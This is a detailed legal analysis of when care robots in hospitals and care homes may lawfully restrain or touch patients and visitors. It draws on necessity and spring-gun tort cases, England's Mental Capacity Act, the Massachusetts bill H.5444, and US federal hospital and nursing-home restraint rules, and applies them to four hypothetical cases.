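The standard case on public necessity is *Surocco v. Geary* (1853). During a large fire in San Francisco, the city's alcalde, roughly its mayor, had a house blown up to stop the flames from spreading. The owners were still carrying out their belongings. The California Supreme Court held that they could recover nothing, even for the belongings they could have saved with more time, because the house would have burned anyway and delay would have made the demolition useless. It warned that a person who destroys a building without apparent or actual necessity is liable.

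A person acting out of private necessity protects their own interests or those of a few people, and normally has to pay for the damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a steamship had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm made it unsafe to leave. As the mooring ropes wore through, the crew replaced them, sometimes with stronger ones. The waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage to it. The Minnesota Supreme Court found that the crew had acted prudently, but made the shipowner pay because the crew had deliberately saved the ship by letting it damage the dock. A dissenting judge argued that a dock owner who contracts with ships accepts the risk of storms.

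The dock owner in *Vincent* could not lawfully have cast the ship off, either. In *Ploof v. Putnam*, which the *Vincent* court discussed, a Vermont court held a dock owner liable because his representative had untied a boat that was sheltering from bad weather. Under these two cases, a person in need may use someone else's property but must pay for the damage.

The necessity cases don't establish that a robot may lawfully shove a bystander aside to reach a choking resident, with the hospital paying for the bruises, though that result seems fair. The cases concern docks, ships and houses, whose owners lose something that money can mostly replace, and *Surocco* described the principle as individual rights of *property* giving way to necessity. A rule that lets people damage a dock to save a ship does not imply that they may break a bystander's wrist to save somebody else.

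The property cases reasonably support touching a person only when the contact is slight and the danger is grave. The argument is stronger if the person touched is creating the danger or is the one being saved. English law has a separate form of necessity for saving the person touched, which does not depend on the property cases.

### People who lack capacity

*Re F* (1989) concerned a hospital patient with a serious mental disability, whose doctors thought pregnancy would be disastrous for her. She could not consent to sterilisation, and under English law nobody else could consent for her. The House of Lords held that the operation would be lawful if it was in her best interests. Lord Goff described a third kind of necessity, separate from public and private necessity, which covers helping someone who can't consent. It applies only if communicating with that person is impracticable and the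 act is what a reasonable person would do in their best interests. His examples include dragging someone out of the path of a vehicle. He also said that necessity does not justify interfering against someone's known wishes, to the extent that they can form those wishes rationally.

In England and Wales, sections 5 and 6 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 now govern most such situations. Section 5 treats an act done in connection with a person's care as if the person had consented, provided the carer first takes reasonable steps to establish whether the person lacks capacity in relation to the matter. When acting, the carer must also reasonably believe that the person lacks capacity and that the act is in the person's best interests. Section 5 does not protect the carer from liability for negligence.

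Section 6 adds two conditions for restraint. The carer must reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person restrained, and the restraint must be proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is. Restraint here includes using or threatening force against resistance, and restricting someone's movement whether or not they resist. So a robot that blocks a resident's way is restraining them even if they turn round without complaint. Section 6 doesn't cover restraining a resident to protect somebody else. The home would need to rely on defence of others for that.

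Neither section authorises a deprivation of liberty, the more serious kind of confinement that Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights regulates. A care home needs separate authorisation for that, usually under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards. The Supreme Court changed the definition on 2 June 2026. Under its 2014 decision in *Cheshire West*, people were confined if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. 39 Essex Chambers' *2026 UKSC 16 Summary* (2026) explains that the court has now rejected this "acid test" and decided that someone who lacks capacity to make decisions about their residence and care can still give the kind of consent that takes their situation outside Article 5.

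Government guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), lists factors staff must now weigh, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions, how staff apply them, their purpose, how normal the setting is, and whether the person objects. No single factor is decisive. Disability charities reacted to the judgment with alarm, according to the International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people*.

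Under the old test, a robot that followed a resident all day and turned them back at the front door would very probably have deprived them of their liberty. Now much depends on how the resident responds. The guidance treats trying to leave and pushing staff away during care as possible objections, so a resident who keeps trying to get past the robot is probably objecting. The robot's log could show how often the resident tried.

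Recent cases suggest that judges take objections seriously. *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, 2026) reports on a woman who was objecting as loudly and often as her condition allowed. The judge rejected the idea that her case was marginal and called it the "very exemplar" of why the state must provide safeguards. *P’s objections to early evening curfew are “compelling” evidence* (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, 2026) describes another case, in which objections to a curfew counted heavily.

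Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (2026) covers the first detailed ruling on hospital treatment under the new test for deprivation of liberty. The case concerned a caesarean section for a 17-year-old with a severe learning disability. The judge said that forcible restraint, even when more than transient, does not by itself prove a deprivation of liberty, but that the restraint, the patient's objection to it and its effect on the patient are all relevant.

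Section 6 still applies in full each time the robot restrains someone. The new ruling only affects when a home needs authorisation for a person's overall living arrangements. A resident can be content to live in the home without having agreed to let a robot hold them.

In American law, the Second Restatement allows a person to act without consent if an emergency leaves no time to obtain it and there is no reason to think that the other person would refuse. This rule fits pushing someone out of the path of a car better than it fits stopping a resident who has said every day for a month that they want to use the stairs. Outside emergencies, a guardian with the necessary power may consent for the resident, and federal rules limit how hospitals restrain patients.

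### What a mechanical device may do

Property owners have long relied on machines to keep people out in their absence. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Brineys, an Iowa couple tired of break-ins at their empty farmhouse, tied a shotgun to a bed and wired the trigger to the bedroom door. Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door and lost part of his leg. He had pleaded guilty to larceny, yet the Iowa Supreme Court upheld an award of $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages. *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) uses the case to examine whether owners may let security robots injure thieves.

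The Iowa court relied on section 85 of the Restatement, under which a landowner may not use a device to do what he could not lawfully do in person. If the device is likely to kill or seriously injure, the owner avoids liability only if the intruder really was someone he could lawfully have harmed that way had he been there. Section 84 covers less dangerous devices. The owner's use of such a device must be reasonable, and either the device must be customary or the owner must take reasonable care to warn likely intruders.

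The law allows mild protective devices to cause slightly more harm than their owners could lawfully cause in person. Barbed wire may scratch a harmless trespasser, even though the owner could only turn that person away. In his article with Burns, Bohlen, the American Law Institute's reporter for the first Restatement of Torts, explains that courts accept this because the injury is small, the fence is usually visible, and nobody can patrol a whole boundary. A care home might claim the same latitude for a robot that guards a locked medicine store. Its claim would be much weaker in a corridor, where it has invited visitors to walk and has staff nearby.

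A warning sign has only a limited legal effect. An English court held in *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820) that a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in a wood could not sue when one shot him. The decision caused such an outcry that Parliament restricted the guns in 1827. According to Bohlen and Burns, a notice may replace the spoken warning that an owner would have to give, but it can't entitle the owner to shoot someone merely to protect property. Likewise, a sign about robots might sometimes count as the first request to leave, but it can't increase the force the robot may then use.

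Bohlen and Burns point out that devices can't tell a lawful visitor from an intruder, warn the person immediately before acting, or choose the right amount of force. The Supreme Court of California raised similar concerns in *People v. Ceballos*, a 1974 criminal case about a gun trap in a garage. It called deadly devices "without mercy or discretion" and said they endanger children, firefighters and police officers. It also refused to let the owner use the tort rule on devices as a defence to a criminal charge.

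A care robot can speak and, with suitable sensors, limit its grip and let go. It can also distinguish people to some extent, though how well needs to be tested. These abilities remove much of the reason for treating it like a spring gun, but they don't entitle the owner to use more force through the robot than in person. They also remove most of the excuse for giving it the extra latitude that courts give to barbed wire. Because a robot, unlike a fence, can ask someone to stop, an owner whose robot grabs someone before speaking should get no allowance for the limits of machinery.

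### Whose belief counts when the robot is wrong

Most of these defences depend on what somebody reasonably believed. If an employee watches through the robot's cameras and operates its arm, the relevant belief is the employee's. A poor camera angle may explain a mistaken belief, but the belief is still unreasonable if the employee could have asked the person what they were doing.

When nobody is watching the robot, the closest precedent is *State v. Green* (1921), a South Carolina case about a fatal spring gun. According to Bohlen and Burns, an owner has a defence if a human guard shoots an innocent person after reasonably mistaking them for a burglar, but not if a spring gun shoots the same person in the same circumstances. A person who pleads self-defence must have actually believed there was a danger and had grounds for that belief. This requirement protects innocent people because a human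 on the spot might notice what is really happening and hold back, which a spring gun cannot do.

If courts applied *Green* strictly, a care home would be liable every time its robot mistook an innocent act for an attack, even if any nurse would have made the same mistake. One argument for this is that a robot feels no fear and can risk waiting a little longer than a person. But here too, strict liability might lead the home to switch off the robot's arms.

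A better rule would follow the reasoning in *Green* more closely. The home should have a defence only if a reasonable carer in the robot's position would have made the same mistake, because a human guard would then have protected the innocent person no better. The home would be liable for errors that only a machine would make, such as mistaking a hug for a stranglehold. This rule also fits Ayres and Balkin's principle about replacing a human agent with an AI one.

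The home should also have to show that the robot acted *because* of the apparent danger. If the log records that the robot gripped a visitor because its software had classified him as a trespasser, the home should not be able to plead afterwards that he seemed about to hit someone. This would replace the requirement that a human defender actually believed in the threat.

Section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act is harder to apply, because a carer has to take steps to establish capacity before acting. Staff can do part of this in advance by assessing whether a resident understands the danger of stairs, recording what would be in the resident's best interests, and setting the robot to act accordingly. But the Act concerns capacity to make a particular decision at a particular time, and dementia can fluctuate. An assessment from March gives reasonable support for stopping a fall in September, but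 much less for a long hold while the resident explains lucidly that their daughter is waiting downstairs.

### Answers to cases A to D

In Case A, where the robot takes a lit cigarette from a visitor beside an oxygen supply, the home's best defence is necessity. The danger is fire, as in *Surocco*, and the cigarette is worth almost nothing. Contact with the visitor's fingers would be slight, and the visitor is both causing the danger and exposed to it. The robot may grip the visitor's hand for as long as it takes to remove the cigarette, and it may stand between the visitor and the oxygen, but it may not detain the visitor afterwards. The defence fails if there was time to ask and the visitor would have put the cigarette out.

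In **Case B**, defence of others allows the robot to block the visitor's arm, or to catch it and hold on until the visitor stops trying to hit the resident. The robot may cause some pain if nothing gentler would stop the blow, but breaking an arm to prevent a slap would be disproportionate. The home does not have to show that the robot spoke before touching the visitor. The home loses the defence if the visitor was only reaching over to straighten a pillow and a reasonable carer in the robot's position would have realised this.

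**Case C.** The home can rely only on its right to remove a visitor whose permission has ended. After a clear request and time to leave, this right could justify at most standing in front of the bedrooms and a light guiding touch toward the exit. The robot must keep the exit clear, or it may imprison the visitor. Even the guiding touch is doubtful, because the home must reasonably believe that only force will work, and having staff in the building will usually defeat the defence. The robot should therefore ask the visitor to leave, wait, and call someone.

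In Case D, the strongest defence in England is sections 5 and 6 of the Mental Capacity Act, and in the United States it is the emergency rule. If a fall is imminent, the robot may stand in front of the stairs or hold the resident for the few seconds it takes to stop the fall and steer them away, but it may not march them back to their room. The section 5 defence fails if staff had no reasonable basis for believing that the resident lacked capacity to decide about the stairs. A resident who understands the risk and wants to go down anyway is in the same position as Marland's partner. After the first few incidents, the home will struggle to show that holding the resident was necessary, because it knows about the stairwell and could put up a gate.

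## Bills that would outlaw restraint by robots

Existing law sometimes lets a care home use a robot to hold someone whom a nurse could lawfully hold. A Massachusetts bill, H.5444, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), would change that. It is mainly a ban on armed robots, but one clause would make it a crime to restrain a person with any robot, armed or not. The state's House of Representatives passed the bill in May 2026, and it then went to a Senate committee. It has not become law.

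### What H.5444 forbids

The bill defines a robotic device as one that can move, navigate or fly and that operates at a distance from its operator or supervisor, following commands or responding to sensor data. This covers a care robot whether software or a remote human controls it. It probably does not cover a motorised hoist that a nurse operates while standing next to it. A door that locks itself when a sensor detects a resident might count, since it moves and responds to sensor data, though a court could well decide that legislators did not mean to include doors.

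Subsection (c) makes it a crime to "knowingly use" such a device to threaten a crime, to criminally harass someone, or to "physically restrain or to attempt to physically restrain another person". It applies to officials as well as private citizens. A first offence carries up to two and a half years in a house of correction (a county jail), a fine of up to $1,000, or both. A repeat offence carries up to ten years in state prison and a fine of up to $15,000. A mandatory minimum of 18 months applies only to armed robots, although the Daily Hampshire Gazette reported it for violators in general. Someone who used an unarmed robot to hold a visitor could therefore receive only a fine.

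Companies could still make and sell robots that can hold people, because the bill's ban on manufacture and sale covers only robots with weapons. But the bill defines a weapon as any device designed to threaten or cause death, injury or "incapacitation", which arguably includes a gripper designed specifically to immobilise people. A court would probably not read the definition that broadly, because the listed examples are items such as firearms, chemical irritants and explosives. An arm designed for lifting patients is even less likely to count as a weapon.

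Anyone harmed by a violation could sue for damages or ask a court to order the hospital to stop. If they won, the hospital would also have to pay their reasonable legal fees. The fee award matters for painless holds, where the damages may be as small as the £5 awarded in *Walker*.

The bill exempts the US Department of Defense, the Massachusetts National Guard and defence contractors. The attorney general may also grant waivers to defence companies, for work on technology that counters weaponised robots, and for solely educational or entertainment purposes, which could include filming a robot seizing an actor. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also gives research as an example of a purpose that could qualify, but a trial on a hospital ward would hardly be "solely" educational. There is no exemption for health care, self-defence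 or rescue, so a hospital could not get permission for a robot to hold a patient back from a stairwell.

The police exemption is also narrower than some descriptions of it. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill Summary* (2025), written by the Judiciary Committee about an earlier version, describes police as exempt when performing their duties. H.5444 only lets them have and operate robots that carry weapons or bomb-disabling equipment. They may use these robots to deal with explosives, to destroy property when someone faces imminent death or serious injury, and for related testing and training. The exemption does not cover restraint, so an officer who used an unarmed robot to pin a suspect would commit the same offence as a nurse who used one to hold a patient.

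Defendants could presumably still plead general defences such as necessity, since the bill does not exclude them. But they could do so only after being charged, and a hospital needs to know whether the robot may lawfully restrain someone before it switches on the robot's arms.

### A steadying arm, a blocked door and a held attacker

The bill does not define "physically restrain". A robot that catches a falling patient and sets them upright does not restrain them in the ordinary sense, but it may if it then keeps an arm round their waist when they want to walk on alone. The clause also does not mention consent. If a patient asks to be carried to a chair and a nurse commands a robot to do it, the patient cannot move freely while being carried, so on a literal reading the nurse has broken the law. A court would probably avoid this result, but legislators could remove the doubt by adding "without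 consent".

A robot that blocks a door is harder to classify. Section 6 of England's Mental Capacity Act would treat this as restraint. The Massachusetts clause has no such definition, and courts tend to read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. By contrast, the Policing Project's *Force*, a set of model rules for police robots, lists obstructing a person's movement separately from touching them. A prosecutor would have the strongest case if the robot blocked the only way out of a room and kept moving to stay in front of the person.

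Holding an attacker is plainly restraint. In Case B, where a visitor is about to strike a resident, a remote operator who closes the robot's hand around the visitor's arm does what the clause forbids, although a nurse who caught the same arm herself would have a good defence. The operator would be legally safer moving the robot between the two people to take the blow. If there is no room for that, the operator has to choose between a possible criminal charge and letting the resident be hit.

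### Whether a hospital "knowingly uses" a robot that acts by itself

A manager who sets a robot to hold anyone entering the medicine store knowingly uses it to restrain people, even if the manager is asleep when it happens. The case is harder when the robot's model selects the hold without that instruction. The hospital knows it is using a robot, but it uses the robot to deliver meals and watch for falls. On the most natural reading, "knowingly" applies to the restraint as well as to the robot, so the hospital does not commit the offence the first time this happens.

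If the incident log then shows a hold every month, a prosecutor could argue that the hospital knows what its robot does. The hospital could reply that it still doesn't use the robot for the purpose of restraining anyone. That defense weakens the longer the hospital leaves the software unchanged, and it would not help a nurse who found the robot gripping a patient and told it to carry on.

The clause therefore most restricts holds that a human chose and could supervise, and least restricts holds that nobody chose. In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari (2023) suggest the opposite approach, that police who use a robot might face more liability when it is more automated. They accept that machines can locate objects in space better than people can, but they saw no evidence then that robots were better at judging whether a person is a threat. They want the law to discourage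 police from leaving such judgments to robots. The same reasoning applies to a hospital that leaves a robot alone on a ward at night.

Earlier versions of the bill made it unlawful to use a robot to restrain someone, and required knowledge only for punishment. A visitor suing for damages could have argued that the hospital's knowledge was irrelevant. H.5444 moved "knowingly" into the description of the unlawful act, so a claimant would now have to prove knowledge too. This makes the bill much less useful to someone held by an autonomous robot, who may already be unable to sue for battery because no human intended the contact.

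### From fines to prison terms

Representative Lindsay Sabadosa and Senator Michael Moore filed the original bill in the Massachusetts Legislature in 2023. That version, H.4103 in the House, set a fine of $5,000 to $25,000 for restraining someone with a robot. A successful claimant could get $500 to $2,000 without proving the amount of their loss, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

In July 2024, the Judiciary Committee rewrote the bill as H.4832, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2024). The new version introduced the prison terms, dropped the fixed and punitive damages, and cut the maximum fine for a first offence from $25,000 to $1,000. This was in one way more lenient for hospitals, which can't be imprisoned, but individual nurses and remote operators would have faced a new risk of prison. Also in 2024, the Senate added Moore's "Responsible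 Robotics" amendment to an economic development bill, according to the Legislature's record of amendments, but the proposal did not become law.

H.4637, the October 2025 version of the Massachusetts bill, ruled out suspending sentences for offenses involving armed robots or reducing them below 18 months, but did not change the restraint clause. H.5444 replaced it in May 2026, and the House passed the new text on 20 May by 155 votes to 1. John Gaskey, a Republican, cast the only vote against it and did not speak on the bill. The only amendment the Legislature lists for the House debate concerned unmanned aircraft and was withdrawn, so representatives never voted on an exception for hospitals.

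The bill went to the Senate Committee on Ways and Means the next day. The Massachusetts Legislature's website still showed it there on 16 July, two weeks before the formal session was due to end, and LegiScan's tracking page, *MA H5444* (2026), lists no later action. Healy (2026) explains in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* that new rules allow formal votes after July on bills in conference committees, but H.5444 was not in one.

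Mintz had suggested that legislators might instead add the text to the 2026 economic development bill. They had apparently not done so by 30 November, when Guariglia (2026) wrote that no laws protected Americans from police use of armed drones and robots. Guariglia wrote the article, *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

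### Why supporters want the ban

Supporters' published reasons are almost all about weapons. In the House debate, Judiciary chair Michael Day mentioned a Tennessee man who planned to attack an electricity substation with a drone bomb and an Arizona teenager who planned to attack a pride parade the same way. When the bill first appeared, the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil-liberties group, published statements from the bill's backers. Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot dog Spot, was worried that people who mount weapons on general-purpose robots would destroy public trust in the robots. Sabadosa added that entrepreneurs need stable rules. The ACLU's announcement lists restraint as one of the bill's three bans, but nobody quoted in it explains why restraint should be a crime or represents a hospital or care home.

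In 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree pledged not to weaponise their robots and to review how customers intended to use them. The pledge does not prevent Unitree from marketing an unarmed robot as a bodyguard. 1X, the maker of NEO, was not one of the six.

The case for banning restraint is still reasonable. A flat ban is easy to understand, and it would stop a landlord or a shop from using robots to detain people and arguing about the justification later. The Policing Project reports a concern that police may use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against a person in front of them. A care company's remote operator would also see residents on a screen. Frail residents can't break a robot's grip, so a ban protects them better than a right to resist.

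### Bills in California and New York

California came closer to passing a law. Its legislature unanimously approved AB 2681, which Mintz describes as similar legislation, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 22 September 2024. According to Mintz, Newsom thought the bill too restrictive because it would have limited beneficial police uses of robots and police use of robotic force in some circumstances. That concern has little bearing on hospitals, but it could also apply to the Massachusetts restraint clause, which has no exception for police.

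New York proposals have differed mainly in whom they would restrict. A 2025 bill covered in Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* is aimed at private citizens. An earlier state bill, S6418, would have barred police from using armed robots, or unarmed ones that could cause injury, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2022), which campaigns for limits on federal power. A New York City proposal described in Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) would have stopped the city's police from using robots in ways substantially likely to kill or seriously injure someone. That standard would not cover a careful hold on a visitor's wrist. Massachusetts is unusual in treating the hold itself as the wrong, whether or not it hurts.

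### Rules for police robots and the case for a rescue exception

Isaacs and colleagues offer a way to decide which rules for humans should also apply to robots. Rules that limit the police should generally carry over, because an arbitrary detention is no less harmful when a robot carries it out. Rules that give officers latitude need a new justification before they apply to robots. For example, the main reason an officer may frisk someone during a stop is the officer's own safety, and a robot does not need that protection. By the same reasoning, a hospital rule that lets staff hold a patient who might hit them should not extend to robots, but a rule that protects the patient might.

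They also doubt that robots should stop people at all, or at least without a human supervising. If a jurisdiction does allow robotic force, they want much stricter standards than for human officers, including strong duties to de-escalate, an independent review after every use, and a weapon that stays locked until a supervisor approves its use. There is time to get approval when a patient has barricaded themselves in a bathroom, but not when someone is about to throw a punch.

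Isaacs and colleagues propose a fund for injuries that courts fail to compensate, modelled on the US programme for vaccine injuries. Manufacturers and buyers of police robots would pay for the fund, which would cover violations of rights as well as physical harm. A similar fund for care robots could compensate a visitor whom an autonomous robot held without causing pain, and nobody would have to prove what the hospital knew.

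The Policing Project wants a moratorium on police robots using force against people. Yet even its rules allow a robot to touch or obstruct someone without consent when necessary to protect that person in a search and rescue operation, or to keep people from "coming into contact with a hazard". This strongly supports an exception in Massachusetts. If a group that distrusts police robots this much would let one pull somebody away from a hazard, it is hard to see why a care robot's operator should face jail when the robot does the same.

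The exception should depend on the danger, not the institution. If legislators exempted all health care, a short-staffed home could have robots hold residents in their chairs all afternoon. "Hazard" is too loose a word for a care home, where it could mean sugary food as well as an open stairwell. A better exception would allow only the contact needed to prevent imminent and serious physical injury, and only while the danger lasts and no gentler step would work in time. It should also cover injury to other people, which the Policing Project's wording does not clearly do.

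That would permit a brief hold at the stairwell in Case D and a grip on the attacker's arm in Case B, but no hold on the visitor who overstays in Case C. H.5444 already requires police to report the time, target and purpose of every use of an armed robot, and legislators could require the same report from a care home each time its robot holds someone.

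## Hospital rules on force against patients and visitors

Hospitals in the United States already work under detailed federal rules on restraining patients. The main rule is section 482.13 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which applies to hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Nearly all general hospitals take part. When the government published the final rule on patients' rights in the Federal Register (2006), it gave patient safety and protection from abuse as the aims. It has amended the section three times since, most recently in 2019.

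The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, writes guidance for hospital inspectors. Under CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026), a hospital that breaks the rules must submit an acceptable plan to correct the problem, or it may lose its Medicare agreement. Few hospitals could afford that, so they have a strong reason to comply even though nobody faces prison under the rules.

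The federal rule does not mention robots, but it applies whenever a patient is restrained, whatever anyone knew or intended. This avoids a gap in the Massachusetts bill, H.5444, which applies only if somebody "knowingly" used a robot to restrain a person. The federal rule allows restraint only for immediate physical safety, no matter who or what does the restraining. That limit would still apply if a hospital argued that a robot is not staff and so falls outside the rule's ban on restraint "by staff" as a means of coercion, discipline, convenience or retaliation.

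### What counts as restraint in an American hospital

The rule, in eCFR's *Condition of participation*, defines a restraint as any "manual method, physical or mechanical device, material, or equipment" that immobilises a patient or reduces their ability to move their arms, legs, body or head freely. A robot's arm is most naturally a device, as a belt is, or at least equipment. If a nurse steers the arm through a headset, a lawyer could also call that a manual method, as using the nurse's own hands would be, but the definition covers both.

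CMS's guidance on the definition of restraint, *A-0159* (2008), applies it in every part of a hospital. CMS generally does not count a device as a restraint if the patient can easily remove it, or a light grasp during an escort if the patient can easily escape it. Whether a robot's grip is a restraint therefore depends partly on the patient. A hand that releases a healthy 40-year-old who pulls with moderate force still restrains a patient too weak to pull that hard. A manufacturer therefore can't promise that a robot with one fixed release force will never restrain anybody.

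The definition excludes some holding. Staff may hold a patient for a routine examination, to stop them from falling out of bed, or to let them take part in an activity without risk of physical harm. The last exception covers a robot that steadies a patient who wants to practise walking, but not one that stops the patient from walking, since that hold prevents the activity.

A robot that only stands in a corridor leaves the patient's limbs free, so it probably does not restrain anyone under the federal definition, although it would under England's Mental Capacity Act. Blocking a doorway can count as seclusion, which the federal rule defines as confining a patient alone, against their will, in a room or area that they are physically prevented from leaving. Hospitals may use seclusion only for violent or self-destructive behaviour. If a robot parks in the doorway of a single room to keep a calm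 but confused patient inside overnight, the hospital is secluding that patient unlawfully, even if a doctor ordered it.

### When staff may restrain a patient

Staff may restrain a patient only to ensure the immediate physical safety of the patient, a staff member or someone else. They must first determine that less restrictive measures would not work, then use the least restrictive technique that will be effective. They must stop as soon as possible, even if the restraint order has not expired.

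These conditions rule out most physical enforcement. Florida's prison rules let officers use force to overcome an inmate's physical resistance to a lawful order, but hospital staff have no such power over patients. If a patient refuses to go back to bed, a nurse or a robot can argue or plead with them, but can't hold them by the arm just because they disobeyed.

Each restraint needs an order from a physician or another licensed practitioner who is responsible for the patient's care. *A-0168* (2020), CMS's guidance on these orders, requires hospitals to specify which kinds of practitioner may give them. In an emergency, staff may start restraining the patient without an order, but they must get one during the restraint or within a few minutes. Nobody may write a standing order for restraint or an order to restrain a patient "as needed".

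For violent or self-destructive behaviour, an order lasts at most four hours for an adult, two hours for a patient aged 9 to 17 and one hour for a younger child. The practitioner can renew it for up to 24 hours in total. After that, a practitioner must see and assess the patient before writing a new order. For patients who are not violent, such as someone who keeps pulling at a feeding tube, the hospital sets its own renewal period.

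When a patient is restrained for violent or self-destructive behaviour, a physician, another licensed practitioner or a specially trained nurse must also assess them face to face within an hour of the start of the restraint. The assessment covers the patient's situation, their reaction to the restraint, their medical and behavioural condition, and whether the restraint should continue. Under its guidance *A-0178*, CMS does not accept a telephone call or a video link. The visit is required even if the restraint ends before the practitioner arrives, so a qualified person must still come to the ward if a robot catches a violent patient's wrist and lets go ten seconds later.

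A practitioner or trained staff member must monitor the patient at intervals the hospital sets. If the patient is both restrained and secluded, a trained person must monitor them continually, either in person or by video and audio from close by.

Staff must show that they are competent before they first apply restraints. Their training covers what tends to trigger a crisis, how to calm people without touching them, how to choose the mildest method for a particular patient, and how to recognise when to stop. They also learn to recognise positional asphyxia, in which a person's posture prevents them from breathing, and need certification in cardiopulmonary resuscitation. After restraining a patient, they record what the patient did, what alternatives they tried, what restraint they used and why, and how the patient responded.

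Hospitals must tell CMS about every patient who dies under restraint or within 24 hours after it, by the end of the next business day after they learn of the death. They must also report a death within a week after restraint if the restraint may reasonably have contributed to it. The main exception is for soft, cloth-like restraints on the wrists alone, for which an internal log entry is usually enough. A robot's metal hand with a rubber skin does not fit this exception because it is not made solely of soft, cloth-like material. If the robot held a cancer patient by the wrist and the patient died within 24 hours, the hospital would have to report the death to CMS, even if nobody thought the hold contributed to it.

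### The stricter rule for nursing homes

Section 483.12 of the same title sets a separate rule for nursing homes that take part in Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Residents have a right to be free from any restraint that the home imposes for discipline or convenience and that their medical symptoms do not require. When symptoms require restraint, the home must use the least restrictive alternative for the shortest time and keep reassessing the need.

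The ban on restraint for convenience is relevant to care robots. Suppose two carers are looking after thirty residents at night, and the home has a robot sit people back down when they get up. The home would probably defend this as fall prevention, but it would be fair to call it convenience if the residents could walk safely with someone beside them, because the robot would then only be saving the home the cost of a third carer.

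CMS's guidance for nursing-home inspectors defines a physical restraint as anything attached to or next to a resident's body that the resident can't easily remove and that restricts their freedom of movement. A robot could meet this definition without touching anyone. If it parks against the front of an armchair and the resident is too weak to push it away, it works much like a locked tray on the chair.

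Assisted-living homes mostly follow state law instead, and neither federal rule covers a robot that a family buys for its own house. So robots tend to be subject to the fewest rules in the places with the fewest staff to supervise them.

### Why these rules give no power over visitors

Under the hospital rule, staff may restrain a patient to protect "others", including visitors. Patients also have a right to see visitors. A hospital may limit visits when that is clinically necessary or reasonable, but it must have a written policy that gives the reasons, and it may not discriminate on grounds such as race, religion or disability.

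None of this allows a hospital to use force on a visitor. Inspectors ask what a hospital does about unwanted visitors and expect security measures that protect newborns, children and elderly patients, but the duty to protect patients does not authorize force against other people. Staff who want to stop or remove a visitor can rely on the ordinary legal defences, such as defence of others and the right to eject trespassers, or call the police.

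The safeguards also don't cover visitors. If a robot pins a visitor's arm to defend a patient, the federal rule does not require an order, an assessment within the hour or a report to CMS if the visitor dies that night. A doctor can't authorise holding the visitor for four hours either. The hospital's robot would need to determine which rules apply before it touches anyone, which can be hard in an emergency department, where a man shouting beside a trolley may be the patient's brother or may be waiting for a doctor himself.

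### Clinical restraint and law-enforcement force

Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Security Issues in Psychiatric Treatment Facilities (Hospitals)* (2017) reproduces federal guidance in which CMS also separates health care from law enforcement. CMS does not consider weapons a safe way to apply restraint, and it counts pepper spray, mace, nightsticks, tasers, cattle prods, stun guns and pistols as weapons. Security staff may carry them if hospital policy and the law allow. But if a guard uses a weapon on a patient, visitor or employee, CMS expects the hospital to treat the incident as a crime and hand the person it was used on over to the police. Staff may not subdue a patient with a weapon and then put the patient in restraints.

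Handcuffs and shackles also count as law-enforcement devices. Police officers who bring in a prisoner may keep the cuffs on, and the officers remain responsible for the cuffs. The hospital must still assess and care for the prisoner as a patient. According to the IAHSS Foundation's *Use of Force Policy, Training and Proper Technique*, CMS requires hospital staff, including security officers, to advocate for the patient in such incidents.

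The American Psychiatric Association's *Position Statement on Weapons Use in Hospitals and Patient Safety* (2024) adopts CMS's definition of weapons but sets a higher threshold for using them. It says only trained and authorised police or security personnel should use weapons, and only against an imminent risk of life-threatening injury that the usual clinical responses can't manage, such as an active shooter. The association cites a study of 154 hospital shootings between 2000 and 2011. In 8% of them, the attacker had taken the gun from a security or police officer.

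That figure is a good reason not to arm a care robot. A determined adult could knock over a 30 kg machine and take whatever it was carrying. Patients would also be unsure whether a robot that brought them lunch and sometimes carried a stun gun was a carer or a guard. Wisconsin's health department goes further than CMS and rejects the routine presence of weapons in psychiatric treatment areas, even when trained officers carry them.

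An unarmed robot is harder to classify. Its hand is not on CMS's list of weapons, and the guidance on handcuffs concerns chain-type devices. A padded hand that a nurse can open at once is closer to a clinical restraint. But if the fingers lock around a wrist and stay locked when the battery runs out, the hand works like a handcuff, and a hospital would have trouble explaining why staff may use it but not handcuffs.

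### What security guidelines and hospital policies add

Local policy governs most of what hospital guards do to visitors. Many hospitals take guidance from the International Association for Healthcare Security and Safety (IAHSS), a professional body for hospital security managers. Its *Guidelines*, now in their 13th edition and free to members, cover physical force in guideline 02.02.05.

Nicastro reports in *IAHSS Releases Updated Healthcare Use-of-Force Guidelines* that one revision of the IAHSS guideline defines force as physical effort to compel cooperation "beyond a guiding touch". IAHSS reviews its guidelines every three years, so details may have changed. Under this definition, a robot that speaks, calls staff or lays a light hand on someone's back is not using force. Holding someone or dragging them out of the room clearly counts as force. Pulling a cigarette from a visitor's fingers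 would also count if the visitor grips it.

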